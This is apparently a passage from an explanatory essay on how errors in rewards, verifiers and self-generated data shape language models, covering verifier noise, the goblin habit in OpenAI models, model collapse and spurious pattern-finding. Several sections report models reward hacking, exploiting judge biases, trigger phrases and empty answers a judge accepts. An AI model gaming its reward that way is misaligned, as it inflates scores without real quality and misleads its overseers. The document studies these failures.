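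Developers usually limit the search by penalising KL divergence from the original model. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that this may fail when errors have heavy tails. Suppose a model gives one worthless answer once in a million times, and the reward model scores it at 10,000. Raising its frequency to 1% adds about 100 to the average reward but only about 0.08 to the KL divergence. The model can therefore get a very high reward while staying close to the original and becoming no more useful. Kwa and his colleagues also proved that relaxing the penalty improves true quality when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality.

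The reward models that Kwa and his co-authors tested appeared to have light tails, so heavy tails probably don't explain the decline that Gao and his co-authors saw. Systematic errors are a more likely cause, since an answer can gain reward from a feature that makes it worse.

Gupta and Joshi describe several later experiments in which training exploited a learned judge:

- One team trained a model against a process reward model, which scores individual steps of reasoning. When the team rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of that gain came from the wording.
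- Another team used a process reward model to score whole answers. A small language model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71% to 31%.
- Experimenters planted eight biases in judges. Training found and exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps.
- Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed harder to exploit, but the models trained against them learned to write answers that the stronger "gold" judge also overrated.

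The last result is a problem for any experiment that follows the 2023 design, because that design relies on the stand-in to show when the scores have gone wrong.

### Verifiers and the t − f condition

A verifier that gives only 0 or 1 can pass many wrong answers, though no single score can be off by more than 1. If right answers pass with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, the difference in their average reward is t − f, the quantity J from the discussion of random error.

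Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. Let p be the probability that the model answers a given question wrongly. If there is one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, then p changes at the rate

−η · [(t − f)/σ] · p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. Everything apart from t − f is positive, so the sign of t − f sets the direction. When t exceeds f, wrong answers die out. When f exceeds t, they take over. When the two are equal, there is no average change.

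According to Rad and colleagues, when t exceeds f, errors slow the learning but do not change where it ends ("rate, not fate"). They estimate that when t − f is 0.5, the model needs roughly twice as much training. The model must already give a right answer occasionally, because the algorithm cannot reinforce an answer that never appears.

They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs while randomly flipping unit test verdicts. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

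| Right answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | t − f | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

As the theory predicts, the effect of training changes direction at the point where right and wrong answers are equally likely to pass. When wrong answers were only slightly more likely to pass than right ones, training destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. When the rates were equal, accuracy barely changed, whereas random rewards produced a large gain in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

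Of the two verifiers with a t − f of 0.3, the one that accepted wrong answers did worse. Rad and colleagues say this supports their calculation of how quickly wrong answers disappear late in training, but the calculation implies the opposite. In it, p eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/n² after n steps if the verifier never rejects a right answer, and only to 1/n if it sometimes does. The verifier that accepted 70% of wrong answers should therefore do better in the long run.

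The σ in their formula is a better explanation, because it matters from the start. For a question that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the same reasoning applied to their groups of eight answers implies that the stricter verifier pushes the model about 25% more strongly towards right answers. This verifier gives few rewards, but they all go to right answers, and dividing by a small σ makes them larger.

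The evidence for "rate, not fate" is weaker than the evidence for the threshold. When the runs stopped, the models trained on flawed verdicts were still behind the one trained on correct verdicts, and Rad and colleagues do not claim to know whether those models would have caught up. In their theory, adding a KL penalty stops p at a balance point above zero that depends on t and f, so errors affect the final result as well as the speed. The experiments also cover only one fairly small model, one type of task and fixed error rates.

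### How much error training can tolerate

Other experiments suggest very different levels of robustness in training. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) has an optimistic title, but it acknowledges that the errors of model-based verifiers are neither uniform nor independent.

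Zhu and Kang (2026) dispute this optimism in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, arguing that some earlier results looked good because supposedly wrong answer keys were often correct. Gupta and Joshi report that 16.4% of the keys in one set built from a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct. Truly wrong keys lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and by 9.8 points when they made up all of it.

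Even the larger loss is surprisingly small. If every key is wrong, no right answer can pass, so t is zero and the t − f condition would predict collapse. But the condition assumes random errors, and a wrong key accepts the same wrong answer every time. Training can also improve the format of answers or strengthen useful habits, as it did with spurious rewards.

Tolerance also depends on the model and the subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct keys with each model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen tolerated up to 70% wrong keys in mathematics and science, but on graph problems, both its results and Llama's worsened at 50%. In mathematics, Llama earned almost the same reward during training however many keys were wrong, which suggests that it was learning the wrong answers too.

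A wrong answer key can reinforce an error if the model already produces the answer the key rewards. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* calls such keys active. Two data sets with the same percentage of wrong keys can have quite different effects if one contains more active keys.

### Errors that training can find

With systematic errors, f can rise as the model learns. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and any wrong answer containing a certain phrase, which initially appears in 2% of wrong answers. Then t − f starts at 0.98, which looks excellent. If training spreads the phrase to every answer, f rises to 1 and t − f falls to zero.

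Egashira and colleagues saw f rise in this way with a verifier that accepted sums within a certain margin of the correct answer. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting nearly all wrong answers, and the model then stopped improving. They then halved the range by accepting near misses on only one side of the correct answer. Although this verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, it led to worse results, especially for OLMo3-7B. They suggest that it consistently pushed the model either to overestimate or to underestimate.

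To explain why some triggers do more damage than others, they use a measure called conditional advantage. This is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would receive from a correct verifier. They trained models with various three-token phrases as triggers and found that the outcome depended on this measure and on how common the phrase was at the start:

| | Answers with the phrase are usually better than average | Answers with the phrase are usually worse than average |
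|---|---|---|
| **Common at the start** | Accuracy tends to level off too low | Accuracy collapses |
| **Rare at the start** | The phrase can spread alongside correct answers, and accuracy levels off | The phrase tends to die out and do little harm |

Chance can determine whether a model finds the error at all. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a judge marked answers to mathematics problems right or wrong. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly because the model discovered that the judge would accept an empty answer. Random variation between runs decided whether the model got into the habit of giving empty answers, and the judge's systematic error made the habit last.

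Not every systematic error is exploitable. In another cited study, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The tests accepted some faulty programs, but the model did not learn to produce more of them.

### Why correcting the average is not enough

If t and f are known, a simple correction removes the effect of random errors on the average reward. Cai and colleagues propose one that replaces each reward r with an unbiased estimate, which for a 0-or-1 reward is

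(r − f) / (t − f).

With t at 0.8 and f at 0.2, a pass becomes 1.33 and a fail becomes −0.33. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. But if t is 0.55 and f is 0.45, a pass becomes 5.5 and a fail becomes −4.5, so individual rewards vary widely around those averages. GRPO would also cancel the correction when it rescales the rewards within each group, so the correction has to be applied after that step. Egashira and colleagues point out that the correction then amounts to a change in the learning rate. Changing the learning rate cannot stop a model from using a trigger that the verifier rewards.

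Occasionally using a correct verifier is more promising. When Egashira and colleagues used one at every tenth step, models that would have levelled off kept improving. Preventing collapse required using it at every second step. The models usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Another approach is to train the judge to reject known triggers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced average false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found triggers that the improved judge accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

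The extra reward for honest work can also be too large. Bottman and Oblomkov also applied their reward scheme to programs, giving the larger reward for calling a program faulty and supplying an input on which it failed. When they set that reward so that trying to find such an input initially yielded three times as much reward on faulty programs, the two models eventually recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct.

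Double Q-learning suggests a more general precaution of using one score to choose and another to judge the choice. A second verifier would reveal that a model had learned to exploit the first, provided the two do not make the same mistakes. That condition is hard to meet when the verifiers are language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models shared so many errors that their combined verdicts were worth only about two independent votes.

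## When a model's own output becomes its evidence

Developers often train a model partly on text that the same model or a predecessor wrote. They sample many outputs, keep the ones a judge scores highly, and train the next model on them. If the judge slightly favours some irrelevant feature, the next model produces that feature more often, and the judge then favours it again.

Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs contain a certain phrase, so the odds are 1 to 999. A filter keeps 20% of the outputs with the phrase and 10% of those without it, and the next model reproduces the filtered collection exactly. If this process repeats, the odds double every round and are 2ⁿ to 999 after n rounds.

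| Rounds | Share of outputs with the phrase |
|---|---|
| **0** | 0.1% |
| **5** | 3.1% |
| **8** | 20.4% |
| **10** | 50.6% |
| **13** | 89.1% |

After five rounds the phrase is still rare enough to overlook, but after ten it appears in half of all outputs. A weaker preference only delays this. If the odds rise by 10% per round, it takes 73 rounds for the phrase to reach half of the outputs.

### The goblins

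The best-documented case is the spread of goblins, gremlins and other creatures in the metaphors of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), this began with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. After users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, staff looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to check for those words too. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

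GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase in March 2026, and this time the mentions gave a clue to their cause. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one of the options, Nerdy, was instructed to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as common per response with this personality as without it.

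Training for the Nerdy personality included a reward meant to encourage its style. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. A reward unaffected by creature mentions would do so in about half. The text does not give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21. If there were exactly 21 and they were independent, such a reward would tend to score the creature outputs higher in 16 or more only about 1.3% of the time.

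This reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit also appeared without them. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both conditions, though they started from a much lower level without the instructions.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that began when training rewarded playful answers. Some of these answers contained creature words, so the model produced those words more often. Some of its outputs then became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words more likely still. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

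OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had begun before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had. In Codex, OpenAI added a standing instruction telling the model not to talk about such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that this wording appeared twice in the prompt. The instruction suppressed the habit without removing it from the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the goblin references back.

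### How far the explanation goes

OpenAI infers that the habit spread from Nerdy training, writing that the evidence "suggests" it. The company doesn't describe retraining a model without the reward, which would show how many of the goblins the reward had caused. It also doesn't describe replacing only the creatures in answers and scoring them again, so the reward may have favoured a kind of playfulness that often involved goblins. The account does not explain why the reward favoured creatures at all.

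It also does not establish how much each stage of training contributed. The parallel rise with and without the Nerdy instructions suggests that the habit spread during reinforcement learning. The goblins in the fine-tuning data suggest that it also spread through that data, but their presence does not show how much they contributed. GPT-5.5 may simply have received the same faulty reward, since its training began before the company identified that reward.

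A later experiment makes the first route more plausible. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to teach two small open models to mention goblins under 15 different system prompts. How far the habit spread depended on the training prompt. Models trained under "You are a helpful assistant" also mentioned goblins under most other prompts, but habits learned under some other prompts stayed largely confined to them.

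Zhao and colleagues measure this as the rate of goblin mentions under the training prompt minus the average rate under the other prompts. The gap was 63.5 percentage points for models trained only under unusual prompts, but 4.8 points for models that had first learned the same habit with no system prompt. The smaller gap is unsurprising, because those models had already learned to mention goblins in ordinary use. Training the models to answer under a playful prompt as they would with no prompt is a better test, because it involved no goblins. This training reduced the gap from 61.9 to 51.3 points and had larger effects on two other habits, sycophancy and reward hacking.

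The error in the Nerdy reward was systematic, so the feedback loop amplified a consistent preference. Training reinforced a feature that the score overvalued, as happens when a reward model is over-optimised. Here, though, reusing outputs in training could also pass that feature to a model that never launched with the Nerdy personality.

The result was a habit of speech. A model that calls a software bug a "little goblin" makes no false claim about the bug's cause. The goblins are therefore good evidence that feedback errors can produce a spurious pattern in a model's behaviour, but little evidence on whether they lead models to assert patterns that do not exist.

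### Auto-suggestive delusions

A model's output can also mislead it without further training, because it predicts each word partly from the words it has already written. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "auto-suggestive delusions" for the errors that follow when a model treats its own action as evidence about a fact it cannot observe. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a fast-food chatbot that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again the next time someone asks.

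To see how this can happen, suppose there is a prize behind one of two doors, with equal probability. A model learns from recordings of an expert who knows where the prize is and points to the correct door 90% of the time, after which the doors open. The model correctly learns that the expert's choice is good evidence. When the expert points left,

P(prize is left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

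Now the model takes the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it points left or right at random. If it points left and treats that choice as it would the expert's, it gives the left door a probability of 90%, although the correct figure is still 50%. It would have become equally confident in the right door if it had pointed right. If it has to point again before the doors open, it will choose left with a probability of 82%, and a second "left" raises its confidence to 98.8%, even though it has learned nothing about the prize.

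The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, written do(a), instead of observations. For a hidden fact θ, an action a and a later observation o, the two ways of updating are

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a) if the action counts as evidence, and

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a) if it counts as an intervention.

The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have acted this way if θ were true. That factor is informative only if whoever acted knew θ. Without it, the left door's probability stays at 50% after the model points to it. If a hint that is right 80% of the time then favours the right door, the left door's probability correctly falls to 20%. It would be 69% if the model had counted its own first choice as evidence.

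Using the remedy requires knowing what causes what. For example, if the organiser hid the prize behind whichever door the model chose, the choice really would show where the prize was.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated an imitator playing five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert it imitates plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the imitator counts its own choices as evidence, choosing a machine raises the odds that it, rather than any particular other machine, is the best by a factor of six. A loss then divides those odds by only three, so they still double after a losing play.

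In one of its three sample runs, this imitator played the same bad machine 19 times out of 20, although the machine paid out only five times. In another, it settled on a different bad machine. An imitator that treated its choices as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three of its sample runs. Three runs of each kind illustrate the difference but are too few to measure it. The arithmetic does explain why the first imitator gets stuck.

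A model can learn to make the distinction if an expert is available during training. The model chooses an action, the expert then reveals what they would have done, and training moves the model towards the expert's choice. Recordings of an expert are not enough, because if the model chooses right where the expert chose left, the recording does not show what would have happened next. Ortega and colleagues describe learning from recordings alone as an open problem, and most of the text used to train language models is a recording in this sense.

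They expect the effect to be negligible when the model's observations reveal the hidden fact, as when a user clearly explains what they want. It should be larger when the request is ambiguous and the model cannot find out more. They based these expectations on theory and did not measure the effect in a language model. Chat formats mark which words came from the model, so later training could teach a model to treat those words differently. "Delusion" is a technical term here and does not imply a fixed belief, as it does in psychiatry.

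The two kinds of feedback can also combine. If a model's guesses end up on the web and then in the next model's training text, they look like any other statements. Ortega and colleagues warn that retraining on that text will only confirm the model's biases.

### Learning from one's own labels

Researchers have measured image classifiers reinforcing their own mistakes. In a method called pseudo-labelling, developers who have only a few labelled photographs train a network on those, use it to label the rest, and continue training on both. Some of the network's labels will be wrong, and training on them makes the network more likely to repeat those mistakes.

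Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) tested this on the CIFAR-10 photographs in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. When only 500 photographs had human labels, a batch of 100 contained about one of them on average, so the network's own labels dominated training. As training went on, the network's confidence in its wrong answers increased greatly.

They tried two safeguards. The first put at least 16 human-labelled photographs into every batch. The second, mixup, discourages extreme confidence by blending two photographs and their labels, so that a picture might be 70% cat and 30% ship. The table shows the percentage of validation photographs that the network got wrong.

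| | 500 human labels | 4,000 human labels |
|---|---|---|
| **No safeguard** | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| **At least 16 human-labelled photographs per batch** | 35.08% | 10.90% |
| **Mixup** | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| **Both** | 13.68% | 6.90% |

In a somewhat different set-up, a network trained on the 500 human-labelled photographs alone had an error rate of 43.64%, so unguarded self-labelling apparently did more harm than good. With 4,000 human labels alone, the error rate was 19.26%, and self-labelling clearly helped. A network's own labels are useful if it starts out accurate enough, and the safeguards lower the starting accuracy it needs.

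Training on its own predictions makes the network overconfident only if something sharpens those predictions. If it gives a photograph a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a ship, and the new label contains exactly those probabilities, there is nothing to correct. Many pseudo-labelling methods sharpen the prediction by recording only the most likely class, which turns 60% cat into "cat". Arazo and colleagues kept the probabilities but also trained the network to concentrate each prediction on a single class, which probably had a similar effect.

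### Model collapse

In self-labelling, the photographs are still real, but when a language model trains on text from an earlier model, the whole example may be synthetic. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the gradual deterioration that can follow over generations of models. The models first lose the rare parts of the original data. Later, their output becomes less varied and bears little resemblance to the original.

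They identify three sources of error. The main one is that every training set is a finite sample, so it can miss rare items by chance. The model may also be unable to represent the data exactly, and the training procedure may not find the best fit.

Sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose again that a phrase appears in 0.1% of outputs, but now nobody filters them. A sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of missing the phrase, and a model that perfectly copies a sample without it will never produce it. In the long run the phrase either disappears or takes over, and its chance of taking over equals its initial share, one in 1,000. Random errors usually eliminate a rare habit, but a systematic preference makes it spread. With the filter from the earlier example, the phrase reached half of all outputs in ten rounds.

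Forgetting can be slow. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the time a model takes to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often the word occurred in the original text. This result applies to simple statistical models that fit their data almost perfectly, but a language model adds errors of its own.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on encyclopedia text, then trained each new generation on text the previous one had written. When given a passage about medieval church towers, the initial model continued with an account of church architecture of doubtful accuracy. The ninth generation, given the same passage, listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Later generations also got worse at predicting the original text. Penalizing repetition made them perform even worse, so repetitive phrasing was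 not the cause of the decline.

More of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the original model would have assigned high probability, but the text also contained more sequences that the original model would hardly ever have produced. The text thus lost variety and acquired new errors, which the later models learned as if they were part of the language.

### When fresh data prevents it

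In these experiments, each generation's text replaced the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compared this with keeping the original data and adding each new batch to it. Across a range of sizes and architectures, models tended to collapse when the data was replaced but avoided collapse when it accumulated.

A simple case shows why. A model estimates the average height in a population from a sample, generates a new sample of the same size around that estimate, and repeats the process 99 times. If each sample replaces the last, the random errors add up, and the variance of the final estimate is 100 times what it was at the start. If the samples accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the total, and the variance is only

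1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/100² ≈ 1.63

times what it was. It would stay below 1.65 however long the process continued.

Systematic errors are more harmful. If every model generates heights that are 1 mm too large on average, replacement shifts the estimate by 99 mm. Accumulation shifts it by 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2 mm, but this sum has no upper limit, so the estimate keeps drifting from the truth, though ever more slowly. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation avoids collapse only under certain regularity conditions.

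Another approach is to include a fixed share of fresh data in each round. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) examines a type of model used mainly to generate images. Errors accumulated when 10% of each round's data was fresh, but the distribution remained stable when 90% was. Shumailov and colleagues, by contrast, found only minor degradation in their language model when they kept 10% of the original data.

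The required share depends on how strongly the loop amplifies an error. Suppose a filter again doubles the odds of the phrase in each round, and the developers then mix the filtered outputs with fresh human text in which the phrase has a frequency of 0.1%.

| Fresh human text in each round | Share of outputs that eventually contain the phrase |
|---|---|
| **None** | 100% |
| **10%** | 80% |
| **50%** | 2.3% |
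| **90%** | 0.11% |

If the filter multiplies a rare habit's odds by k and a fraction φ of the data is fresh, the habit takes off when (1 − φ)k is greater than 1. Preventing this takes at least 50% fresh text when k is 2, but only about 9% when k is 1.1, so the safe percentage varies between training loops.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability, and conclude that training needs more human data than earlier work implied. Their guarantee is extremely demanding. Suppose training is free of error, the model generates outputs with exactly the probabilities it has learned, and the rarest human output has a probability of one in 1,000. The condition then calls for more than two million human examples for every synthetic one. But in this case their equation for the model's distribution θ reduces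 to

dθ/dt = μ(θ_human − θ),

where μ is the ratio of human to synthetic data, and θ approaches the human distribution for any μ above zero. Their theorem gives a ratio that is sufficient, and collapse does not necessarily follow below it.

Other results seem more pessimistic. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from generalising better. This is compatible with the mild damage in the language-model experiment, because a model can stop improving without getting worse from one generation to the next. Researchers call both "model collapse". *Position* (2025), a paper on the terminology, counts eight definitions of the term, some of which conflict, and argues that the debate has reduced a complicated question to an oversimplified threat.

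Developers can also check synthetic data before reusing it. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) describes work in which a verifier admits only high-quality outputs or people choose among them, and reports that human curation can prevent collapse. But such selection can introduce its own systematic preference, as the Nerdy reward did. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), existing remedies assume that developers control the training loop, know which model generated the data, or have reliable labels. OpenAI controlled its training loop, but it could filter out mentions of goblins, raccoons and pigeons only once it knew which words to look for.

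## Finding order in random input

The goblin habit leaves open whether models also assert patterns that do not exist. Random numbers are the simplest test.

Ishikawa and colleagues used 724 series of whole numbers. Some followed a clear rule, such as adding the same amount each time (arithmetic), multiplying by the same amount (geometric) or adding amounts that grow steadily (difference series). Others were quasi-ordered: they followed such a rule except for one term that was off by 1, as in 1, 9, 17, 25, 32. A hundred series were random numbers from 1 to 99, and another hundred were random but always increasing. Each of five models received five terms of each series and explained the regularity in one sentence, which produced 3,620 explanations.

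An explanation counted as a success if it did not contradict the numbers. The answer "it is random" also counted for any series without a clean rule. Success rates averaged 100% on arithmetic series, 98.8% on geometric series and 85.4% on difference series. They fell to between 34% and 42% on quasi-ordered series, 35.4% on increasing random numbers and 26.8% on fully random series. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, did best on random series with 52%, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did worst with 0%.

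The 26.8% figure overstates how well the models did. Only 12.8% of their answers called a random series random, and the other 14% included in the figure gave a rule that happened not to conflict with the numbers. Such rules can be very contrived. In a pilot, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash explained 2, 33, 9, 25, 51 by starting with 2 and 33 and then making term n the square of 2n − 3, plus two if n is odd and at least five. The extra two is there only to turn 49 into 51, but the researchers accepted the rule as valid. Counting every reported rule as a false alarm gives a rate of 87.2% on random series.

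Most of the rules failed much sooner. In the series 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed that each term comes from reversing the digits of the previous one and alternately adding and subtracting 29. That gives 74 correctly (45 + 29), but the next term should be 18 (47 − 29), and the series has 24. Both o3 and the smaller o4-mini also tried atomic numbers, tarot, the Bible and telephone country codes, none of which fitted.

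Using five terms probably made false rules more likely. Ishikawa and colleagues reasoned that almost any rule can be made to fit four numbers, while six or more would make the randomness clearer, so the rates might be lower for longer series. The short series partly excuses over-elaborate rules that fit, but not rules that fail at the third number.

### Permission to say "random"

The prompt began "Please explain the regularity in the following number series", which implied that there was one. A person reading that in an exam would assume so too. Ishikawa and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with an added sentence saying that the models could call a series random if they found no significant regularity. The share of random series that the models called random rose from 12.8% to 75.8%.

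| | Random series called random, original request | Random series called random, with permission | Quasi-ordered series called random, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 5% | 83% | 12% |
| **o3** | 28% | 87% | 18% |
| **o4-mini** | 14% | 93% | 35% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 17% | 30% | 0% |
| **Llama 3.3** | 0% | 86% | 3% |

The last column shows that most models used the offered word far more often for random series than for quasi-ordered ones, so they could tell the two apart and were not simply repeating it. Their answers to the original request mainly reflected a readiness to report patterns (their criterion) rather than a failure to detect the difference (their sensitivity). This is clearest in Llama 3.3, which gave a rule for every random series when asked to explain the regularity, but separated random from quasi-ordered series better than GPT-4.1 or OpenAI's two reasoning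 models when allowed to use the word. It was still poor at describing the order it had detected, with success rates between 11% and 25% on quasi-ordered series.

Gemini is the exception. Even with permission, it gave rules for 70 of the 100 random series, and none were correct when checked. The wording of the request explains little of its behaviour.

The extra sentence may also have pushed some models too far the other way. When it was included, o4-mini called 59% of the quasi-ordered difference series random, although each had only one altered term. A more neutral question, such as whether the series had any regularity, would have been useful. Ishikawa and colleagues tried only these two versions of the prompt and note that a better one might improve the results. They had no human participants, so we cannot say whether people would have resisted the leading request any better.

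### o3 as judge of its own answers

The 3,620 explanations were too many to grade by hand, so o3 graded them all, including its own. The grading request included how each series had been generated, and therefore which ones were random.

In the pilot, o3 and the researchers each gave 21 explanations one of four verdicts, and they agreed on 17. They disagreed only once about whether an explanation was acceptable, when o3 rejected a rule that the researchers had allowed. One error in 21 is compatible with a true error rate as high as 24%. A judge told that a series is random may also reject rules for it too readily, so the models may have given contradictory rules slightly less often than the published 73.2%. This matters less for the effect of permission, because an answer that calls a series random is easy to recognise.

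Ishikawa and colleagues also conclude that o3 asserted patterns it recognised as false, because it rejected many of its own rules when acting as judge. It approved only 52 of its own 100 answers on random series. Those 52 included 28 that called the series random, so it had rejected 48 of its 72 rules. But o3 rejected them only later, in a separate request that asked it to check the rule and told it that the numbers were random. It may never have checked the rule while writing it. The result does show that o3 could often have caught the error.

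### Choosing between two groups

*Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* compares models with people on three tasks adapted from psychology. Nine models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, did each task 100 times, and 91 to 99 people per task gave usable answers.

In one task, participants read 39 statements about animals in two groups and chose which group a new teammate should come from. The larger group had 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller had 9 and 4, so 69% of each group's acts were good. Another task had the same structure but was about two companies' shares, with 16 favourable and 8 unfavourable statements about one company and 8 and 4 about the other. In the remaining task, participants rated from 1 to 7 to what extent two events might be connected.

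| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose the smaller group of animals** | 46% | 15% |
| **Chose the company with fewer statements** | 40% | 31% |
| **Average rating of the connection** | 4.34 | 5.37 |

The paper treats 50% as the unbiased result in the two choice tasks because the proportions are equal. By this standard, the models associated the larger group with good behavior, although the evidence contained no such link.

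There are good reasons to doubt that standard. Suppose someone starts with a uniform prior, which means that before reading anything they consider every possible rate of good behaviour equally likely. After seeing g good acts among n, their best estimate of the rate is

(g + 1)/(n + 2).

This gives 19/28, or 0.679, for the larger group and 10/15, or 0.667, for the smaller. The larger group is a slightly better bet, so someone who always took the better bet would never choose the smaller group. By the paper's measure, that person would have a stronger illusion than any of the nine models.

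The result does not depend on the uniform prior. A larger sample moves an estimate further from where it started and closer to the observed 69%. Anyone who expected fewer than 69% of acts to be good should therefore prefer the larger group, and anyone who expected more should prefer the smaller one.

The comparison with people is also less direct than it looks, because running one model 100 times is more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people. A slight but consistent preference can dominate a single model's answers, whereas different people's preferences may cancel out.

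### When the larger group is worse

A control in the paper partly answers this objection. It gave the larger group 16 good acts and 8 bad ones (67% good) and left the smaller group at 9 and 4 (69%). The four models in this control still chose the smaller group only 22% to 35% of the time. A uniform prior does not justify this preference, because it now gives estimates of 0.654 for the larger group and 0.667 for the smaller.

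A somewhat stronger prior can favour the larger group. Someone who starts as if they had already seen three good and three bad acts from each group estimates the share of good acts at 0.633 for the larger group and 0.632 for the smaller. A prior with equal numbers of good and bad acts favours the larger group once it counts for more than about 5.3 acts in total. In the shares version of the control, the larger group had 14 favourable and 8 unfavourable statements and the smaller had 8 and 4, so the prior must count for more than 8 statements. These assumptions are not extreme, so this control alone does not show that the models were irrational.

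All the controls together are more informative. The table shows the same four models' average choices, with estimates based on the prior of three good and three bad acts.

| Good and bad acts in each group | Estimated rates of good behaviour | Chose the second group |
|---|---|---|
| **18 and 8, against 9 and 4** | 0.656 against 0.632 | 16.5% |
| **16 and 8, against 9 and 4** | 0.633 against 0.632 | 29% |
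| **9 and 4, against 7 and 6** | 0.632 against 0.526 | 29.5% |
| **9 and 4, against 9 and 4** | Equal | 44.5% |

If the models were estimating rates in this way, and preferred a group more strongly the further ahead it was, their preference would be strongest in the third row and almost absent in the second. Instead, it is strongest in the top row, where one group simply has twice as many acts, and it is as strong in the second row as in the third.

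Subtracting bad acts from good ones fits better, and puts the first group ahead by 5, 3, 4 and 0. The fit is loose, but it suggests that the models were responding to the total amount of favourable text. Three of the models were also told to compare only the proportions and ignore the totals. Two of them still chose the smaller group only about a quarter of the time, which sample size cannot justify because the instructions ruled it out.

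The 50% baseline is wrong, but the paper's broader claim that models mistake the amount of evidence for its strength is probably right. Some of the preference for the larger group may still come from the content of the statements. The smaller group's good acts include attending a lecture on water lilies and running five miles a day, which are weak reasons to choose someone as a teammate. Even when both groups had the same number of acts, GPT-4o chose that group only 37% of the time.

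A model can also choose a teammate without asserting that the groups differ. The instructions asked for a preference based on a "general impression" and said there was no right answer. Asking the models to estimate the share of good acts in each group would have directly tested whether they believed the groups differed.

### Suspicious events

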